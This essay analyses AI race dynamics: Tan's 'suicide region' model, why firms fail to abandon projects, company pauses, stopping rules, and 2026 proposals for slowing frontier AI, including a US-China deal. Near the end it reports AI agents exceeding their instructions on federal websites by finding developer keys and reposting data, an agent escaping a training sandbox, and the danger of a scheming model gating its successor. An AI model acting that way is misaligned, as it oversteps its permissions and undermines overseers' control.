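When a technology is uncertain enough, rivals may all hold back at first. But in most models of such races, a firm that moves too early can lose only its own investment. In *The Suicide Region* (December 2025), Tan examined what happens when the first mover's mistake could ruin everyone. A revised version appeared in May 2026 as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

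### Tan's model of the race

Two sides are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. The model uses five quantities:

- V is the value of the system if it is aligned.
- I is the cost of deploying it.
- π is the probability that it is aligned, which rises with time spent on safety research.
- D is the loss that each side suffers if it is misaligned.
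- S is the share of the value that goes to the follower.

The expected payoffs are

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The follower can lose D even though it deployed nothing. When a side compares leading with following, the expected loss (1 − π)D therefore appears in both payoffs and cancels out. Each side prefers to lead if

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

The size of the catastrophe makes no difference to this choice. It does affect whether the leader can expect to gain anything by deploying, which requires

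V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Between these two thresholds, each side would deploy at an expected loss because it expects to lose more by following. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being aligned, and the follower gets none of the value. If V is 30 and D is 100, the leader expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −6, and the follower expects −20. Each would rather lead than follow, even though together they expect to lose 26.

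| Loss to each side from catastrophe (D) | Each prefers to lead if V is above | Leader expects to gain if V is above | Both sides together gain if V is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

A worse catastrophe raises the second threshold but not the first, so it widens the range in which the sides deploy at a loss. The values in the last column are higher still because they include both sides' losses, while the leader counts only its own.

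The race gets worse if each side believes it is the more careful one, because the people most worried about catastrophe would then have the most reason to hurry. Suppose each side thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has only a 75% chance. With a D of 100, the threshold for wanting to lead falls from 12.5 to 6.25. With a D of 200, it falls to zero, so each side would deploy even a system worth nothing to it, to stop the other from going first.

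### Does the danger really drop out?

Tan compares leading with following but leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys. In the example with a D of 100, both sides would then get 0. A developer loses 6 by deploying, and loses 20 by waiting if its rival then deploys. Counting only this one decision, it should deploy if it thinks its rival is more than 30% likely to deploy.

If D is 1,000, that figure rises to 93%. A greater danger can therefore deter a developer that thinks its rival might hold back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, likewise finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the first mover's gain. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side expects the other to keep accelerating.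 The disagreement is largely about what rivals believe about each other, and monitoring and agreements could change those beliefs.

The other assumptions matter too:

Tan expects the cancellation to hold with more than two players. But more players also make restraint harder to rely on. If five rivals each independently had a 10% chance of deploying, the chance that at least one would deploy is 41%, which is high enough for a developer in the first example to go ahead.

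If the leader would lose 100 in a catastrophe and the follower only 50, the threshold for wanting to lead doubles from 12.5 to 25. The danger stops affecting the decision to lead entirely only when both would lose the same amount.

In the model, the winner takes all the value. If the follower kept 30% of it, the threshold would rise to about 31. Several companies now sell AI systems of similar ability, so a company that comes second today loses much less than it would in the model. That could change if one system gave its owner a decisive military or economic advantage.

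Tan acknowledges that the thresholds come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment, and leaves it to later research to estimate the value of being able to wait. The model explains why rivals might deploy too early, but a developer can't use it to calculate how much a three-month pause is worth.

### Changing what the winner gains and loses

One of Tan's remedies is to make the leader liable for more than its share of the damage. Before deploying, a developer would put money into a catastrophe bond or a locked account. In the equations, it loses the money if its system turns out to be misaligned. The amount must be at least 2D, or 200 in the example, to make the developer wait as long as both sides together would want.

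Under another rule in the paper, the developer forfeits the money for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. In the example, 40 would then be enough, because the developer would be certain to lose it. Under either rule, nobody could put up twice the cost of human extinction. Tan accepts this and thinks liability would work best against severe but survivable disasters, though smaller sums would still narrow the range.

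The other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a "windfall clause" that commits the winner to give away part of its profits. In the example, the follower would need a 40% share when D is 100 and about 49% when D is 1,000. But in the case that worries Tan most, the winner would have overwhelming power and could break its promise. A rival that expected this would have no reason to slow down.

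Tan also warns that monitoring can help early in a race but hurt near the end. Early on, it can show the leader that its rival is years behind and that there is time for safety work. Near the end, a rival that sees the leader is weeks from deployment may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

### Why companies keep failing projects alive

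Even a developer without rivals might fail to stop. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) argues that a staged investment is flexible only because the firm can abandon it, and that firms find this hard when their own work affects the outcome. The holder of a share option can't affect the share price, but a company developing a technology can respond to every bad result by trying something else.

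Such a company can never prove that a project has failed. A missed target shows only that this team didn't reach it with this much time and money. A different method might work, or the product might suit other customers. Failed experiments also suggest uses that nobody had thought of when the project began. Since most projects have no end date, managers negotiate over when to quit.

AI developers could treat a safety assessment in the same way. If N+1 fails an honesty test, staff can retrain it, limit it to internal research, add a monitor or question the test. Any of these may be reasonable. But suppose an unsafe system has a 20% chance of looking acceptable under each new plan, independently of the others. After five plans, there is a 67% chance that it has looked acceptable under at least one.

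Managers and executives also see the same project differently. For an executive with many projects, each is an option the company holds. A manager who works on only one is, in Adner and Levinthal's phrase, "being the option", and may lose their career if it ends. At one high-technology firm, managers spoke of projects on "death row", which the firm had formally recognised should end but whose termination kept being postponed.

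Psychology also makes stopping harder. Adner and Levinthal cite Barry Staw's research on escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action. In Staw's best-known experiment, from 1976, business students chose which division of a company should get research money and then learned that it had done badly. They then gave that division more money than did students who had taken over somebody else's choice. The students were spending imaginary money, so the experiment can't show how strong the effect would be at an AI company, where people may have years of work and a large shareholding at stake.

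Adner and Levinthal recommend fixing a project's scope, milestones and deadlines in advance. Their *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) objects that researchers who replied to their article treated abandonment as a simple matter of implementation. They see a tradeoff, because a firm that sticks to strict criteria will waste some of the good ideas it discovers along the way.

Continuing after a loss can also be sensible if a firm can't easily restart the project and expects to learn something important soon. A strict stopping rule could make an AI developer drop an alignment method that needed only another month. But the case for a strict rule is still stronger here than in ordinary business, because continuing with an unsafe generation could cause a catastrophe rather than just a financial loss.

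Their article also suggests how outsiders could tell whether a developer would really stop. Firms that manage real options well should abandon projects earlier and more often than other firms. If a developer has built many generations of AI and never rejected or delayed one after a bad assessment, there is little evidence that it would.

### Would companies use their AI for alignment at all?

Raymond Arnold argued in the 2023 essay *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* that bootstrapping alignment requires a company that can go slowly for a long time, with strong support throughout the organisation. Otherwise, staff may slip into using powerful systems too quickly, or leave and take the company's ideas to somebody less careful.

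A developer could try to depend less on company culture by having an AI check each training job and reject dangerous ones. This would protect against impatient staff. But if generation N did the checking, it would control whether N+1 was built, which would be a serious mistake if N were scheming.

Some employees of AI companies seem to want a slower pace. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 1,134 of them signed an open letter in July 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project) explains that the signatories wanted governments to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Signing a letter is much easier than accepting a long pause at one's own company, but the letter suggests that a chief executive who called a pause would have some support.

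Dickens expects companies to use most of their AI for capabilities work, and thinks competition will give them an excuse. When the first company builds human-level AI, the second will probably be a few months behind. The leader can say that it needs its AI systems for capabilities work to stay ahead, and it can keep saying this until the systems are dangerous.

Companies might answer that today's models are far from dangerous, and that they will change their priorities when the danger is close. Dickens replies that a company with this intention should prove it by putting safety first now. This test is demanding because a company might sincerely think that safety work will matter more later. But unless its behaviour visibly changes, outsiders can't distinguish such a company from one that will never change its priorities.

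Giving alignment a constant share of labour could still be enough. If AI made a company's workforce 20 times as large and 5% of it worked on alignment, alignment would get as much labour as the whole company had before. Capabilities work would get 19 times as much as alignment, so the result would depend on how quickly each kind of work became harder.

OpenAI did not give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, which supports Dickens's view. Anthropic moved staff to safety work in November 2026, which is evidence against it. Neither company has shown what it would do with AI that could replace most of its researchers.

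### When developers have held back

OpenAI stopped development in July 2026, after the cyberattack on Hugging Face, and again in September, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Hours before the second pause, the company had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. Some had found developer keys for Department of Education data, and others had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The agents obtained no private information.

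Constantin links the September pause to a different incident, in which an agent escaped a training sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain it). OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and expects to have to pause again as AI develops.

These pauses show that developers can stop despite competition. They are also evidence against Tan's prediction that "warning shots", or limited disasters, won't slow the race unless they lead to new rules on liability or sharing. But the prediction is about a race in which coming second means losing almost everything, and OpenAI faced nothing like that in September. The US government was also less cautious than OpenAI, with President Trump saying in the same week that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

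OpenAI was responding to incidents that had already happened, some of them publicly known. A bad safety assessment could be much easier to ignore. It might be a disputed result, seen by only a few employees, about harm that a model hadn't yet done. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is closer to what alignment bootstrapping requires, because no incident prompted it.

In both cases, the company alone decided when to stop and when to resume. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It didn't specify a test for this, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had kept its word.

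### Making a stop credible

Under a stopping rule, a developer commits in advance to halting or delaying the next stage if certain results occur. For example, it could commit to delaying N+1 for three months if an outside team got a hidden fault past the developer's checks more than once in 20 attempts. Staff would find it harder to dispute whether the developer had broken such a rule, though they could still disagree about whether the rule was good.

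By contrast, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The commitment is broad, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince the company of this. The people who would have to be convinced founded Anthropic on the belief that AI can be built safely.

Even a precise rule may not bind the company that wrote it. Adner and Levinthal point out that a whole firm can hardly commit itself to a narrow response, because keeping the commitment may not be in its interest when the time comes. An executive can impose a rule on a project team, but nobody inside the company can impose one on the executive, so someone outside has to be able to enforce a rule meant to bind the whole company.

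An outside evaluator helps only if it has enough power and staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework under which CAISI, a US government agency that tests AI, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline. If CAISI had only enough staff to finish six of every ten evaluations in time, the other four models could be released unevaluated. Companies would also have a reason to release more often.

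Governments can be more forceful. In June 2026, for example, the US ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5. But that model was public, and alignment bootstrapping mostly happens inside companies, where generation N may help build N+1 before anyone outside knows N exists.

### Three proposals from 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders each published proposals for slowing AI down. The AI Futures Project had published its own in July, in *AI 2040*. The three differ mainly in who would decide to stop.

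| | Amodei's proposed law | OpenAI's capability limits | AI 2040's US-China deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The government | AI companies by agreement, with society deciding how far AI may go | The US and Chinese governments |
| What they measure | Risks, using company assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside companies | How well models predict text, and whether people can still monitor them | Mainly where AI chips are and how developers use them |
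| What has to stop | Training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk | Progress past a limit without adequate safeguards | Rapid automated AI research, then further progress during a pause in the mid-2030s |
| What remains unclear | How much risk is unacceptable | The first limit, who checks and what the penalty is | How the two governments would decide that it is safe to continue |

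Amodei's proposed law would provide much of what alignment bootstrapping needs. Companies would have to assess a model's alignment before training it or using it internally, and the government could block either step. The 60-to-90-day waiting period discussed earlier would also become compulsory. Amodei wants a clear administrative process for blocking models, so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret.

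Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable, because nobody yet knows how to assess the risks reliably. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which inspectors can measure more easily than a model's safety. A cap wouldn't require anyone to recognise a dangerous system, but it would also slow research on safe ones.

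Amodei also wants to change companies' incentives through a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a leading company also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that it could promote good practices from second place. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want AI companies to remain legally liable for the harm they cause, but think liability alone is not enough. This fits Tan's calculation, since no company could pay for the worst outcomes.

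**OpenAI's limits** would cap how capable AI may become relative to people, and could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. OpenAI thinks cautious companies need shared rules so that they don't fall behind. These rules are an attempt to solve the problem in Tan's model by making each company more confident that the others will wait.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the measure, perplexity, a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

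Perplexity is easier to measure than alignment. Models with lower perplexity can do more reasoning without writing it down, so a falling score might be an early sign that monitoring will get harder. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without lowering its perplexity. Companies that agreed to limit only how far perplexity falls could keep making their models more dangerous in other ways.

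The larger problem is that nobody would have to comply. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that rival developers had already backed Amodei's call to slow down in September. Setting a numerical limit and having an inspector check it would test whether their support was sincere.

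### The deal between the US and China

Neither of these proposals would bind Chinese developers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Amodei has also proposed an agreement with China that would require safety tests and limit how fast AI could improve itself. At the same time, he wants to slow Chinese AI with export controls and better security at American companies. The controls might buy time if talks fail, but they could also convince China that the US wants to win the race rather than end it.

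*AI 2040* centres its plan on the agreement. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal that lets both countries take the time they need without worrying that the other will race ahead. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), inspectors would track 98.5% of AI chips at audited sites. The technology for checking compliance would take one to two years to develop, and it would be about ten years before computing power could be hidden.

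If there were 100 million such chips, 1.5 million would remain untracked. Whether that is enough for a secret project depends on how efficiently developers can use them. The deal includes measures to slow the discovery of better algorithms. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan, one critic says these are too weak without restrictions on sharing research. Another commenter points out a difficulty with such restrictions. If American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would know if somebody found a very efficient method, and either could use it secretly.

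Counting chips also doesn't settle when developers should stop. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan details how governments would monitor developers but includes no procedures for deciding how to respond. Adner and Levinthal found the same problem in companies. Two governments could have the same evidence about a model and still disagree about whether it had failed, especially if one stood to gain more from continuing.

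Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the United States and China would sign a deal at all. The deal would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions the United States would be least likely to accept. China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. This objection is strongest while both governments think they can win safely. In the earlier example, two sides that each expected to lose 1,000 in a catastrophe would have much more reason to accept an unequal deal than two that expected to lose 10.

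An agreement could also break down after several years. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives this risk as a reason to allow some AI progress during the deal, citing the START nuclear treaties, which fell apart after thirty years. If a deal had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 26% chance of collapsing within ten years and 60% within thirty. The summary is sympathetic to a stricter alternative, Plan S, which would hold AI back for longer. It favors Plan S if the deal is likely to last and more capable AI would add little to safety research. It favors continuing to build AI during the deal if the deal is fragile and the AI would be both safe and useful.
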